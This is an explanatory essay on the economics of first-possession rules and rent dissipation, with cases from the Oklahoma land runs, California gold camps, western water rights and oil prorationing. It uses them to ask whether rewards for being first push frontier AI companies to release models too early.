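# Do rules that reward being first cause premature deployment of frontier AI?

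## What is a first-possession rule, and why can it make people move too early?

A first-possession rule gives ownership, or another lasting benefit, to whoever first takes, files, finds or arrives. *Allocation*, an Open Casebook chapter for law students, gives the common-law version as "first in time is first in right". *Original Assignment of Private Property* (Bouckaert 1999) traces such rules from Roman law, which gave wild animals and abandoned goods to the first taker, to the US Homestead Act of 1862, which offered farms to families who settled on them. People follow the same idea without any law when they look for parking or a restaurant seat.

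A first-possession rule gives a scarce right to whoever claims it first. It is one kind of allocation rule; a government could instead hold a lottery or an auction, or hand out quotas. Economists have criticised first possession since the 1960s because people who expect the right to go to the first comer will start pursuing it before it is worth having.

That criticism may apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that releases a model before its rivals may win customers who stay. It may also already be in business when a new regulation exempts or favours existing firms, which lawyers call grandfathering. If such rewards are large enough, they could lead to premature deployment, which means releasing a model when society would have been better off waiting longer, even after accounting for the benefits people would have missed in the meantime.

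### Rent, and how competitors use it up

In economics, rent is the value of a resource or market position beyond the cost of obtaining and using it. If a farm yields crops worth 250 a year, and the farmer's labour, seed and tools could have earned 200 elsewhere, the rent is the other 50. Other people will compete for that 50. Rent dissipation is the loss of this value when people racing to get it move too early, duplicate each other's efforts or work carelessly.

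In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986), the economist David Haddock gives the example of "free" student tickets to a college football game. He was replying to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had defended first possession. If the team is popular, students line up before dawn to get a ticket, and nobody gains from the sleep they lose. If the college had auctioned the tickets instead, it would have received roughly the value that the queue destroyed.

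In *Right on Time*, a short 2020 comment on the economics of possession, Allen argues that races and queues both lead to full dissipation "at the margin", which means that people keep joining until the last one to join expects to gain nothing. Allen's examples of races are patents and the Oklahoma land rush, and the example of a queue is the line for underpriced concert tickets.

Haddock distinguishes a race from entry into a monopolised industry, a kind of competition economists usually welcome. When a new firm challenges a monopoly, output rises and the price falls, so buyers gain more than the existing firms lose. When a new claimant joins a race for a plot of land, there is still only one plot. The newcomer's effort raises everyone's costs of getting it without lowering the price for any buyer. It is unclear whether competition between AI companies is closer to the monopoly case or the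 land case, and the answer could differ from one part of the business to another.

### A plot of land and a fish

The form the waste takes depends on what the first possessor gets to own. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) distinguishes possession of an entire stock from possession of a one-time flow from it. The first possessor of a plot of land owns a stock, which includes this year's harvest and all later ones, while someone who lands a fish owns only that unit of the flow and has no claim on the shoal.

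For some resources, a first-possession rule could apply either to the whole stock or to each unit taken from it. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) gives the example of the American bison, where a legal system could give a living herd to the first person to claim it, or a single animal to the first person to kill it. The second rule emerged because guarding a live herd against other hunters would have cost too much. First possession applied to each unit taken from a shared pool is called the rule of capture, and it also governed barrels of oil.

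A race to claim land wastes what the claimants spend before anyone owns it, but it doesn't damage the land. Under the rule of capture, where people own only what they catch, the race never ends because the next fish is always unowned. People take too many fish, which damages the resource itself.

Bouckaert illustrates this with a river in a region that is drying out. Each user spends 10 on drawing water. With 50 users, the average return is 60, so each makes a profit of 50 and total profit is 2,500, the most the river can give. Then ten more people arrive and the average return falls to 50. Each newcomer makes a profit of 40, so they have good reason to come, but each of the 50 earlier users is now 10 worse off. Together, the newcomers gain 400 and the earlier users lose 500. More people keep arriving for the same reason until there are 90 users, each of whom gets back exactly the 10 they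 spend, and total profit is zero.

Lueck and Miceli show that, in general, *n* identical users each add effort until the cost of another unit equals a weighted average of the marginal product and the average product. The marginal product is what an extra unit of effort adds to everyone's combined total, and its weight is 1/n. The average product is what a unit of effort brings in on average, and its weight is (n − 1)/n. A sole owner (n = 1) counts only the marginal product and uses the resource at the right rate. As *n* grows, the weight shifts to the average product, and in the limit the rent (the resource's value minus the cost of the effort) falls to zero.

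The remedy therefore depends on whether people are capturing a flow or claiming a stock. Lueck observes that for a flow, the law tends to limit who may enter and to restrict the sale of access rights. That does little for a race over a stock, where the problem is that people claim it too early.

### Barzel's timing argument

The economist Yoram Barzel was the first to study how early such a race begins, in *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968). He wrote about research, but his reasoning also applies to land and much else. Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977), credited him with seeing that technological information resembles fisheries and oil pools because nobody has exclusive control of it.

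Suppose a project costs 100 to start. Its yearly benefit would be 1 today and grows by 5 percent a year whether or not anyone has started it, perhaps because the population it would serve is growing. The interest rate is 10 percent. Whoever starts the project owns its benefits forever.

If there is only one possible claimant, delaying the project by a year saves 10, the interest on the 100 not yet spent, but gives up that year's benefit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the yearly benefit reaches 10, which happens in year 46. The future benefits are then worth 200, which is 10 divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate. Subtracting the 100 spent leaves a gain of 100 in year 46, which is worth 1.0 today.

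| Start in year | Yearly benefit at the start | Value of all later benefits, at the start | After paying the cost of 100 | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 54 | −46 | −6.18 |
| 32 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 7.4 | 148 | 48 | 0.88 |
| 46 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 20 | 402 | 302 | 0.75 |

Now suppose that several equally capable people want the project. Anyone who plans to start in year 46 will lose it to a rival who starts in year 45 and does almost as well, and someone else will then prefer year 44. Economists call this preemption, which means acting before a rival to take the larger reward that goes to the first. The undercutting stops in year 32, because starting any earlier would lose money. By then the yearly benefit has reached 5, and the whole future stream is worth exactly the 100 it costs. The project therefore starts fourteen years too soon and its value falls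 from 1.0 to zero, even though each claimant did the best thing available given what the others would do.

Lueck and Miceli give both dates as formulas. If the benefit begins at R and grows at rate g, the interest rate is r and the cost is C, the best start is ln(rC/R)/g and the race start is ln((r − g)C/R)/g. The project therefore begins ln(r/(r − g))/g years too early, whatever it costs. Faster growth widens this gap. If the benefit grew by 8 percent a year instead of 5, the race would begin 20 years too early.

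Haddock applies the argument to farmers in the eastern United States who are considering a move to an empty plot in the West. Their labour and tools earn 200 a year in the East. In the West the same resources would earn 200 in some year *t*, with 10 more for each year after *t* and 10 less for each year before it. Someone ought to move in year *t*. With a discount rate of 10 percent, competition brings the move forward to ten years before *t*. With a move that early, the losses before year *t* and the surplus after it both come to 1,100, valued at year *t*, and cancel out. Epstein had called premature acquisition a tolerable cost. Haddock replies that the cost equals the entire benefit of bringing the land into use.

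### When one rival has an edge

Equal rivals are the worst case, because racing destroys the project's entire value to them. Suppose instead that one rival's cost is 80 and the others' is still 100. Without competition, the lower-cost claimant would wait until the yearly benefit reached 8, in year 42, and the project would be worth 1.25 today. But the others would start during year 32, so it starts just before then. It pays 80 for a future stream of benefits worth about 100, and that gain of 20 is worth 0.8 today. The threat of a race therefore reduces the project's value to this claimant by a little over a third.

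A wider cost gap can eliminate the waste. At a cost of 50, the cheaper claimant's own best date is year 32, so the threat from the others no longer affects when it moves. Bouckaert points out that only the gap between the two lowest-cost claimants matters here. Claimants with higher costs make no difference because they would never have won.

Lueck finds that where a first-possession rule could set off a race for a stock, property law tends to assign possession when the differences between claimants are greatest. In Bouckaert's account, "finders keepers" fits this pattern because ownership depends on finding something by accident, which people can't race to do.

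Lueck and Miceli note that a laggard may be able to buy the leader's cheaper technique, which would make the competitors equal again and restore the full loss. But they also cite game theorists who found that if all the competitors know one another's abilities, the weaker ones may never enter, and the leader can take its time. On this theory, the waste should be worst among closely matched companies that are unsure how far along the others are.

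### Harm to outsiders

A company with no rivals may also release a product too early because of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Lueck and Miceli retell the standard example, from the economist Ronald Coase, of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. The rancher isn't racing anyone, but he adds cattle until one more would bring no profit, ignores the trampled crops, and ends up with too large a herd. If bargaining were free, the neighbour could pay him to keep fewer cattle, but such a deal is harder to imagine when the harm falls on millions of strangers.

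Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model new technologies whose risks society learns about over time. In their model, gradual adoption is best, but firms that do not bear all the damage from misuse do not follow that path. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that private firms have an incentive to adopt faster than is good for society because they bear only some of the costs.

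Racing and ignoring harm to outsiders are easy to confuse because both bring the start date forward. We can separate their effects using the earlier project. Suppose that starting it also does harm worth 50 to outsiders, and that whoever starts it pays none of this. The true cost is then 150, so the best time to start is year 54, when the yearly benefit reaches 15. A monopolist counts only the cost of 100 and still starts in year 46, eight years too soon. Equal rivals still start in year 32, which is 22 years too soon. The race accounts for 14 of those years and the ignored harm for the other eight. Started in year 32, the project is worth −2.0 to society, which is worse than never starting it.

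Removing one cause of the early start leaves the other in place. Merging the rivals into a single firm would delay the start only to year 46. If the race continued but whoever started had to pay the full 50, the start would move to year 40, and the race would still use up the project's entire value.

It is also hard to say how much of the loss each cause is responsible for, because the answer depends on which cause is removed first. The gap between the race's −2.0 and the best possible outcome, 0.67, is 2.67. Stopping the race first recovers 2.5 of that, but stopping it after charging for the harm recovers only 0.67. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI labs that endanger one another, and the share of excess risk he attributes to the contest likewise depends on which force he removes first.

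An AI model's premature release is not, by itself, evidence of a race, because a monopolist that ignored the harm to outsiders might also have released it too early. Attributing the early release to a race requires showing that a rival, or the prospect of one, changed the release date.

### Developing a model and deploying it

Deployment here means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. Training and internal use come before that, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, treats them separately. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a separate duty to assess risk from the company's own internal use in its published safety framework.

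Companies can race to develop AI without racing to release it, or the reverse. A lab might train its next model as fast as it can and then keep it in-house for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes such a lag between internal and deployed capabilities in its model of AI competition. Hurried training is therefore weak evidence of premature deployment, and a careful release schedule does not show that development was unhurried. Whether delaying release reduces harm depends on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the risk of disaster comes from developing the technology and that using what already exists adds none. If that is right, holding back a finished model does not reduce the risk. If the main harm comes from what customers do with a model, the release date matters most.

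### Advantages made by law and by markets

Legislatures create some rewards for being first. Patents are the clearest example, since the patent office can turn away the second applicant however good the application. Other rewards come from the market. A first-mover advantage is the extra profit or market share a company gets from being earlier, holding quality equal. If a company leads because its model is better, it would have led anyway, so its success is little evidence of the value of speed.

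A legislature can amend a filing rule if it dislikes the effects. But when customers stay with the first product they tried, there is no statute to amend, so any remedy has to target the companies or the customers.

Market leads also tend to be less secure than legal titles, because a latecomer is free to compete for an established product's customers, though it may struggle to win them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a leading AI developer that keeps its position by releasing new models. This seems closer to Lueck's example of fish than to his example of land, because the company wins customers only for a time and then has to compete again. Each contest would then be for a smaller prize than permanent ownership of a market, but there would be many more contests.

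### What racing can do well

Innovation economists usually worry that firms develop and adopt new technology too slowly, not too quickly (Gans 2024). The reason is that inventors keep only part of what their inventions are worth. Baker (2007), writing on antitrust, cites research finding that innovation benefits society far more than it benefits the firms responsible. He treats excessive effort to innovate as a theoretical possibility, with the wasteful patent race as the leading candidate.

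Barzel's arithmetic shows how a race can help when the developer keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose the original project harms no outsiders, and the developer and the public each get half the benefit. A lone developer waits until the total yearly benefit is 20, in year 60. Equal rivals start as soon as their half of the future stream covers the cost of 100, which happens when the total yearly benefit is 10, in year 46, the best date for society. The race uses up all the private profit, but the public's half is worth the full 1.0 today. With a lone developer, the public would get 0.5 and the developer 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Rivals would start too early if developers kept more than half the benefit, and too late if they kept less. Whether rivalry makes AI companies release too soon therefore depends partly on this share, which nobody knows with much precision. *The Economic Depreciation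 of Artificial Intelligence Capital* has a release game in which a planner acting for society would release models more often than competing firms do, and a cartel would release them less often.

Limiting how long a right lasts is one way to adjust the share. Haddock argues that a patent that expires shrinks the prize, which makes rivals less willing to take early losses. In the example, exclusive rights lasting about fourteen years would be worth half as much as permanent ones, and rivals racing for them would move in year 46. A lawmaker would need to know the growth and interest rates to choose that term. Haddock concedes that a uniform patent term is unlikely to be ideal for any particular invention, and is confident only that an infinite term would be worse.

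First-possession rules can also make information public. Crouch (2026) argues that a patent system which rewards the first inventor to file encourages prompt disclosure and gives competitors more certainty. Under the older American system, an inventor who had the idea first but filed second could still win by proving diligent work on it in the meantime, which made disputes harder to resolve. Crouch likens the change to *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case in which the majority awarded a fox to the man who caught it, while the dissent favored the man who had been chasing it. Other people can verify that someone caught a fox or filed an application.

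Allen points out that an early and clear title can also be traded, so if the wrong person gets it, the right one can buy it, provided that trading costs little. Kitch thought that a patent granted early could let its owner coordinate later development, which many researchers would otherwise duplicate. On this view, the answer to a race is sometimes to award the prize sooner, before the contestants have spent much.

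An auction, the usual alternative, also has costs. Lueck and Miceli note that the state must first establish its own claim to the asset, survey and police it, and decide on the size of the lots. If all that costs more than the race would waste, first possession is the better rule. A government also can't auction things no one has thought of yet. Haddock asks how a government in the 1700s could have sold rights to the electromagnetic spectrum. He accepts a first-possession rule with a time limit for inventions because he sees no workable alternative. He does not apply this reasoning to most land, which people could see and measure before they settled it, and which a government could claim and sell.

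## What happened when land, gold and water went to the first claimant?

Between 1889 and 1895, the US government opened five parts of what is now Oklahoma to settlers by holding races. People lined up at the border and set off at a gunshot. The first person to reach an unclaimed plot, usually of 160 acres, could file for it as a homestead. In 1901 the government opened another large area by lottery. Because the government distributed similar land under two rules within a few years, Oklahoma offers the clearest test of whether racing for land wastes its value.

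### The Oklahoma runs

Barzel's argument is about the year people start, but the government fixed the start of the Oklahoma land runs to the minute. Settlers who waited for the signal therefore competed on speed.

Suppose a plot is worth 100 to each of several equally good riders, and each extra mile per hour reduces a rider's gain by 10, because of spending on better horses and the risk of injury. Each rider would go a little faster rather than let another take the plot, so the winning speed rises to 10 miles per hour, where the winner gains nothing. If the plot were worth 200, or if each extra mile per hour reduced the gain by only 5, the winning speed would be 20 and the winner would still gain nothing.

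Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, adapted Barzel's analysis to this kind of race and tested it with the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims from the five rushes and the lottery. Claimants moved faster when the land was better and when racing cost less. Allen and Leonard conclude that people used up potential rents by investing in speed, although speed alone doesn't measure how much of the land's value they lost.

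Much of the harm came before or after the race. In *Order and Disorder*, the historian Alvin Turner describes the fourth land run, which opened the Cherokee Outlet in September 1893. More than 2,000 families were already waiting in southern Kansas at the end of 1892. Many people in the camps could find no work and lived in tents, often close to starvation.

The government worried most about "sooners", people who slipped in before the run started and hid near the land they wanted, so it required everyone to register during the week before. At Arkansas City the line was about a mile long and four people wide, and some people slept in it for up to three days. At least ten people died of heatstroke and similar causes. Registration did little to stop the sooners, because people could collect a certificate and then hide. Turner thinks sooners took as much as a third of the best land. At one starting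 point, a crowd broke through the line ten minutes early, and a soldier shot one of the leaders dead.

The race also led to poor choices. The government barred anyone who had already entered the Outlet from claiming land there, so people who obeyed the rule could not inspect a plot before racing for it. Many farmers later found that their plots were unsuitable for crops. In some cases four or more people claimed the same plot, and settlers with disputed claims could not risk investing much in the land.

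Popular accounts may greatly overstate how many people took part. Maguire and Wiederholt (2018), in *1889 Oklahoma Land Run*, give 50,000 as the generally accepted figure for the first run. The area covered about two million acres, enough for at most 12,500 farms. Before the 1893 run, newspapers predicted 200,000 participants. Turner notes that people who wanted an early opening often exaggerated the numbers. About 115,000 people received certificates that year, but some of these were fraudulent, while many people in the lines never managed to register. Allen and Leonard took up the popular figures in a 2018 working paper, *Did Hundreds of Thousands Rush During the Oklahoma Land Openings?*

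A smaller crowd would mean fewer wasted trips, but it would not prevent waste among those who went, because two closely matched riders are enough to use up the value of a plot.

### The 1901 lottery

Officials kept holding runs because they disliked the alternatives. An auction would have shut out most people without land or money. A lottery would have given casual speculators the same chance as serious farmers, and officials thought the hardship of a run might discourage the speculators. But Turner reports that many people joined the runs only to sell their claims, often within weeks. Officials stopped holding runs after sooners caused trouble again in the one in 1895.

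Kevin Cook's HistoryNet article describes the lottery that followed. John Lacey, a congressman from Iowa, had complained that five or six men often claimed the same plot, and that it took an army to protect settlers during a race. Ethan Hitchcock, the Secretary of the Interior, wanted to replace what he called "the old method of wild scramble".

In July 1901, people registered at El Reno or Fort Sill, chose one of two land districts, and received a permit to enter and inspect the land. Clerks checked for anyone who had registered twice, then put each person's card in an envelope. On July 29, boys too young to claim land began drawing the envelopes from two large revolving boxes. People could choose plots in the order their envelopes were drawn, and the land offices began recording their choices on August 6, at 125 a day. The government auctioned the town lots separately.

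About 164,000 people registered for roughly 13,000 farms, so about one in thirteen won one. The farms differed greatly in value. The first person drawn for the southern district could choose land beside the new town of Lawton, and people expected that land to be worth $20,000 to $40,000.

The lottery removed the race across the prairie, but people still had to get to a registration office. One couple, aged 82 and 69, walked for a month with their two daughters after their horses died. When registration opened at El Reno, several thousand people were in line, and some had waited more than 24 hours. The town's water pumps then failed during a heatwave, while at least 15,000 visitors were there. Others had camped at the edge of the land since the spring of 1900. The details of the draw came too late to spare them the wait, because Congress did not finish the legislation until March 1901 and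 the president announced the details only in July.

A lottery can use up a prize's value too if entering is expensive. Suppose each farm was worth $1,000. With one winner for about every thirteen entrants, a place in the draw was worth about $79. If the trip to register cost everyone $79, the entrants would together have spent as much as all 13,000 farms were worth. People who lived nearby paid less and so kept some of the gain. Letting people register by post would have reduced these costs, but would probably have attracted more of the speculators officials wanted to keep out.

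Bohanon and Coelho (1998), in *The Costs of Free Land*, modelled land runs and lotteries and examined evidence from the Oklahoma openings. They conclude that participants lost some, and possibly all, of the benefit of the free land, and that the two methods imposed different real costs. One reason to expect a difference is that a faster horse improved a rider's chances in a run, which pushed rivals to find faster horses too. In the lottery, people could not improve their odds by spending more after they registered, and they could use the time before the draw to look at the land.

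### Homesteading without a starting gun

Across most of the West, settlers chose when to go. Under the Homestead Act, they received full ownership of a plot after living on and farming it for five years. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, argued that the race to claim land wasted much of the land's value. Settlers moved while farming still lost money, like the farmers in Haddock's example.

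The requirement to live on the land made this problem worse. People could also buy most of the same land for $1.25 an acre, again on a first-come basis (Allen and Leonard, 2024, *Late Homesteading*). A buyer owned the land at once and could leave it empty until farming was profitable, but a homesteader had to move there and start farming. Homesteaders who claimed land early therefore had to use it early.

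Land worth less than $1.25 an acre attracted only homesteaders. The government could have avoided the rush by keeping this land until its value rose enough for someone to buy it. Economists therefore had to explain why it gave the land away.

Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, proposed that the government wanted people on western land early. The Confederacy, foreign powers and Native nations all threatened its control of that land, and settlers helped to secure that control by living there. Allen and Leonard (2026), in *Why the Rush?*, develop the argument at book length and describe homesteading as a way to establish sovereignty without military force. If they are right, the early settlement that led to settlers' losses also brought a benefit that doesn't appear in farm incomes.

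But most homesteading took place after those threats had faded. Of the 1.27 million homesteads that Allen and Leonard counted in 16 western states, 63 percent dated from after 1895. In their 2024 article, they argue that by then the government was worried that Native nations could challenge its land seizures in court. It had taken large areas under treaties that tribes had signed under duress, that it had later changed on its own, or that it had never ratified. Once settlers had farms and towns there, the land was hard to give back, even if the tribe eventually won its case.

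Late homesteads were concentrated on land that the government had taken in this way, as the theory predicts. Allen and Leonard also describe a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Doubts about the government's title lowered the land's value, so fewer people would pay $1.25 an acre for it and homesteaders claimed it instead. This could have happened without any plan to strengthen the government's position. Their evidence for a plan is that Congress repeatedly rewrote the homestead laws over these years but always kept the requirement to occupy the land.

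Even if the theory is correct, it shows only that early settlement was useful to the US government. Native nations bore much of the loss. The Cherokees, for example, had refused cattle ranchers' offer of $3 an acre for the Outlet because they wanted to keep the land for future use. As Turner recounts, President Harrison then banned grazing there, which ended their lease income, and they sold to the government for $1.40 to $2.50 an acre. A settlement date that suited the government could still have been far too early once Native nations' losses are included.

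Early settlement may also have affected how people use the land today. *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* compares homesteaded land with land that the government sold for cash between 1862 and 1940. Homesteading had a negative effect on modern land use that differences in land quality and legal title could not explain. The proposed reason is that early homesteaders hindered later development.

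### Gold claims

Unlike settlers in Oklahoma, who raced under government rules, gold miners in California had to write their own. After the discovery of gold in 1848, miners spread out over federal land, and the government did little to control them. Some fought over claims, but most joined camps that agreed on rules for claiming ground and settling disputes.

*The Extralegal Origins of First Possession* examines the rules of 128 mining camps from 1850 to 1867. Almost all set a maximum size for a claim, and a miner could usually hold only one. Miners also had to work their claims or lose them. In 1852 the Springfield district required work on at least one day in three during the mining season. In 1853 the Jamestown district gave miners three days after locating a claim to dig a ditch one foot wide and one foot deep on it.

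A size limit on claims reduces what anyone can gain by arriving first and leaves more ground for later arrivals. A work requirement discourages people from claiming ground they don't intend to mine. The camps allowed larger claims over time, probably because fewer newcomers were arriving and miners needed more ground to make a living as gold became scarcer.

Historians disagree about what these rules were for. John Umbeck thought they created clear property rights, and that claims were similar in size because miners were about equally able to use force. Karen Clay and Gavin Wright argued that the rules mainly gave miners an orderly way to take over ground as others moved on. Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson emphasised the miners' ideas of fairness. If Clay and Wright are right, miners had less reason to race for a claim, because it protected their current work but didn't give early arrivals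 a lasting hold on the best ground.

There is little evidence on how much the gold rush wasted. Leonard and Libecap (2015), in *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, cite work by Clay and Jones on the earnings of California miners, many of whom made only what they could have earned in other jobs. This fits the theory that people keep joining a rush until the last to arrive gains nothing. But workers in any trade that is easy to enter tend to earn about the going wage, so ordinary earnings alone don't show that the rush wasted the value of the gold.

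### Western water

Miners needed water to wash gold from gravel, and farmers in the dry West needed it for irrigation. Older law gave the use of a stream to the people who owned land beside it, which was little help to someone whose field or mine was miles away. Most western states instead adopted a rule called prior appropriation. The first person to divert water and put it to use gets a lasting right to that amount and can carry it away from the stream. When water runs low, people with earlier rights get theirs before people with later ones.

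Giving water rights to the first claimant seems likely to start a race, since an early right is permanent and worth more than a later one. But Leonard and Libecap studied water rights in Colorado and found "no basis for rent dissipation, even in a rush to claim", meaning no reason for the race to use up the value of the rights.

There were many places to divert water, and newcomers didn't know which were best. Early claimants had to spend more on searching but might find an excellent site, while those who waited could learn from earlier claims but risked finding the best sites taken. Nobody could race straight to the best site without first looking for it, and these searches produced information that later arrivals could use.

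The argument holds only if searching reveals what a site is worth, that value stays stable, and other people respect the claims. Stream flow did not meet these conditions. Settlers did not understand how severe droughts could be, so they overestimated future stream flow, claimed too much water and built too many dams and canals. This waste came from poor information, and a single owner who knew as little about the climate might have made the same mistake.

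Leonard and Libecap reason from the conditions in which people claimed water and do not measure how much value a race destroyed. The 2015 version of their paper uses data on about 7,800 Colorado water rights to study where people claimed water and how much they took. Their model takes as given when each group of claimants arrives, so it can't be used to test whether people came too early. The paper gives good reason to doubt that first possession always wastes the full value of a resource, but weaker evidence that claiming in Colorado was well timed.

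### Why some rushes wasted more than others

In Oklahoma, surveyors had divided the land into plots before the runs began, and everyone knew when and where to race. Riders who lost had usually learned nothing useful to anyone else. In Colorado, part of people's effort to be early went into finding good places to divert water, which would have been worth doing even without rivals.

Waiting was also generally worth more to farmers than to miners. Much western farmland was becoming more valuable as railways and settlers arrived, so a homesteader who moved early gave up the benefit of starting later, when conditions were better. Gold near the surface was usually worth digging as soon as someone found it. A rule that made miners work their claims quickly therefore did less harm than one that made farmers occupy land before it could support them.

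Waste also depends on whether a claim is secure after it is made. Alston, Harris and Mueller found that the longer the gap between defining legal property rights and enforcing them, the greater the potential for waste, especially through violence. During the 1893 run, many settlers held or lost their plots at gunpoint, while others later faced rival claims in court. The 1901 lottery did not end such conflicts entirely. According to HistoryNet, one winner dug a well, built a shelter and went back to Kansas for his family. When he returned, another man was on his land, and the winner had to go to court to remove him.

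## Why did oil producers drill too fast, and what slowed them?

Unlike Oklahoma's homesteaders, American oil producers worked under the rule of capture, so they could lose any oil they had not yet pumped to a neighbour's well. Courts adopted the rule when they knew little about how oil moves underground. In 1889 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court compared oil and gas to wild animals, because they can escape from one person's land to another's. The legal scholar Bruce Kramer explains in *Unitization* that landowners own whatever comes up through wells on their land, even if a neighbour can prove that some of it flowed from next door. In 1907 a Pennsylvania court asked what the neighbour could do about this and answered, "Nothing; only go and do likewise."

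The rule even protected waste. In an 1893 case, a gas producer who had no customers left his well open and let the gas escape. Two neighbours who drew on the same gas sued him and lost. But in 1903 a Kentucky court ruled against a company that had used 90 million cubic feet of gas to make $12 worth of lampblack, a soot pigment, while pressure fell in a competitor's wells.

### How fast pumping loses oil

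Oil usually lies between a layer of natural gas and a layer of water, with more gas dissolved in the oil. All of this is under pressure. A well lowers the pressure around it, so oil flows towards it from the surrounding rock, including rock under other people's land. A company that drills more wells therefore gets a larger share of the field.

But everyone on the field depends on the same pressure. When producers take oil out quickly, more gas and water come up with it and the pressure drops. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) explains that in fields where dissolved gas drives the oil, the gas then comes out of solution and escapes first because it is lighter. The remaining oil thickens, some of it stays trapped for good, and producers have to pump out the rest at much higher cost. At the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, pressure fell by 46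 percent between 1947 and 1952.

If two farm owners share an oil reservoir and both pump slowly, they recover a million barrels between them and sell the oil at $1 a barrel. Each spends $100,000 on wells and makes a profit of $400,000. If one owner spends another $50,000 on wells and pumps fast, total recovery drops to 800,000 barrels, but he gets 600,000 of them. If both pump fast, they recover only 600,000 barrels and split them equally.

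| | B pumps slowly | B pumps fast |
|---|---|---|
| A pumps slowly | A makes $400,000, B makes $400,000 | A makes $100,000, B makes $450,000 |
| A pumps fast | A makes $450,000, B makes $100,000 | A makes $150,000, B makes $150,000 |

Each owner makes $50,000 more by pumping fast, whatever the other does. When both pump fast, their joint profit falls from $800,000 to $300,000. Oil left in the ground accounts for $400,000 of the loss and extra wells for the other $100,000.

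A company with 90 percent of an oil field has good reason to pump slowly because it bears most of the cost of falling pressure, while a company with 1 percent bears almost none of that cost and may draw much of its oil from under its neighbours' land. Landowners also hurried companies by granting short leases that lapsed if production did not start soon.

Drilling too fast was expensive on the Hendrick field in West Texas, discovered in 1927. Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, report that companies drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 each, when one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly. In the first five months of 1928, they also spent $3.8 million on tanks because they were producing oil faster than they could sell it. On the neighbouring Yates field, which held more oil, producers had agreed to limit output, and storage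 cost $274,000.

### Why limits on output won

Producers considered three remedies. One company could buy all the leases on a field, which would give that company a sole owner's reasons to go slowly. The companies could keep their leases but unitize the field, running it as one operation and dividing the proceeds by an agreed formula. Or they could adopt prorationing, which caps the field's total output and gives each producer a quota.

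Buying leases and unitizing both save more oil and money than prorationing, but they require everyone to agree on what each lease is worth. That was hard even for experts. In federal lease sales, the second-highest bid was often only half the winning one. Prorationing avoided the problem because each company kept its wells and nobody had to set a permanent value on a lease.

Libecap and Wiggins studied how this worked on the five largest fields found in Oklahoma and Texas between 1926 and 1935. Because a field might have a few large companies and many tiny ones, they calculated how many equal-sized firms would give the same concentration of ownership.

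| Field | Equivalent number of equal-sized firms | Private agreement to limit output | When producers complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates, Texas | 1.9 | Within two months | From the start |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within one month | At first, until small firms began breaking the limits |
| Hendrick, Texas | 10.0 | None | Once the state imposed limits |
| Seminole, Oklahoma | 14.0 | None | Once the state imposed limits |
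| East Texas | 64.6 | None | Only during military occupation in 1931 and under federal controls in 1933 |

Five fields are too few to rule out every other explanation. But low drilling costs do not explain why the race was harder to stop in some fields, since Yates and East Texas had the lowest costs and opposite results. Oklahoma City's experience also suggests that the number of firms mattered. The private agreement there broke down after drilling spread from open country into the city, where small lots let in many small companies.

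More than 1,000 firms were operating in the East Texas field by early 1933. The governor had twice declared martial law and closed the field. Large companies generally supported limits on production, while small ones fought them in court or ignored them. Seven small firms with 94 acres between them were producing about 500 barrels per acre a day, compared with a field average of 10, mostly by draining oil from under their neighbours' land. They sued when the state tried to cut their output.

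To win over small producers, regulators often set quotas per well instead of per acre, so a company could raise its quota by drilling more wells. In September 1931, each East Texas well was allowed to produce 225 barrels a day. Companies drilled about 110 new wells a week over the next year and a half, and the state had to keep cutting the quota to hold down total output. By December 1932, the quota was 37 barrels. Wells that needed pumps were allowed 40, so companies put pumps on wells that flowed without them, at a cost of $3,500 each. A congressional committee later counted 23,000 unnecessary wells on the field, where one acre in the town of Kilgore had 27 wells.

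Prorationing slowed pumping but shifted some of the competition to drilling. It may still have saved a great deal compared with no limits. The economist Erich Zimmermann compared ten fields discovered before formal regulation with ten discovered afterwards. After 15 years, the older group was producing 8.6 percent of its peak output and the newer group 73.9 percent. That gap exaggerates how much the limits slowed the decline, because a cap also lowers the peak that later output is measured against.

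Estimates disagree on whether prorationing saved money. In the late 1940s, industry sources estimated that prorationing in four states saved $10 billion a year by preventing unnecessary wells. In 1964 the economist Morris Adelman estimated that it added $4 billion a year to production costs. Both could be roughly right if the first figure compares prorationing with an uncontrolled race to drill and the second compares it with a well-run field.

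Agreements to limit output also risked violating antitrust law, since competitors who agree to produce less can push up the price. The Yates producers' agreement was working, but they asked Texas to enforce it in 1928 because they feared prosecution.

### The gain that producers missed

Unitization could have saved much more. Once one company operates the field for everyone, it has no reason to drill along property lines or drain a neighbour's oil. It can also put gas or water back underground to keep up the pressure. In 1942 and 1943 the trade journal *Oil Weekly* forecast that early unitization would raise recovery to between two and five times the uncontrolled level in fields driven by dissolved gas, the type that stood to gain most.

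Some other early estimates were too optimistic. In the 1920s a federal board thought producers were recovering 20 to 25 percent of the oil and could recover 85 to 90 percent with controlled pumping. But in 1957 the *Oil and Gas Journal* put recovery at 44 percent for fully unitized fields and 39 percent for partly unitized ones.

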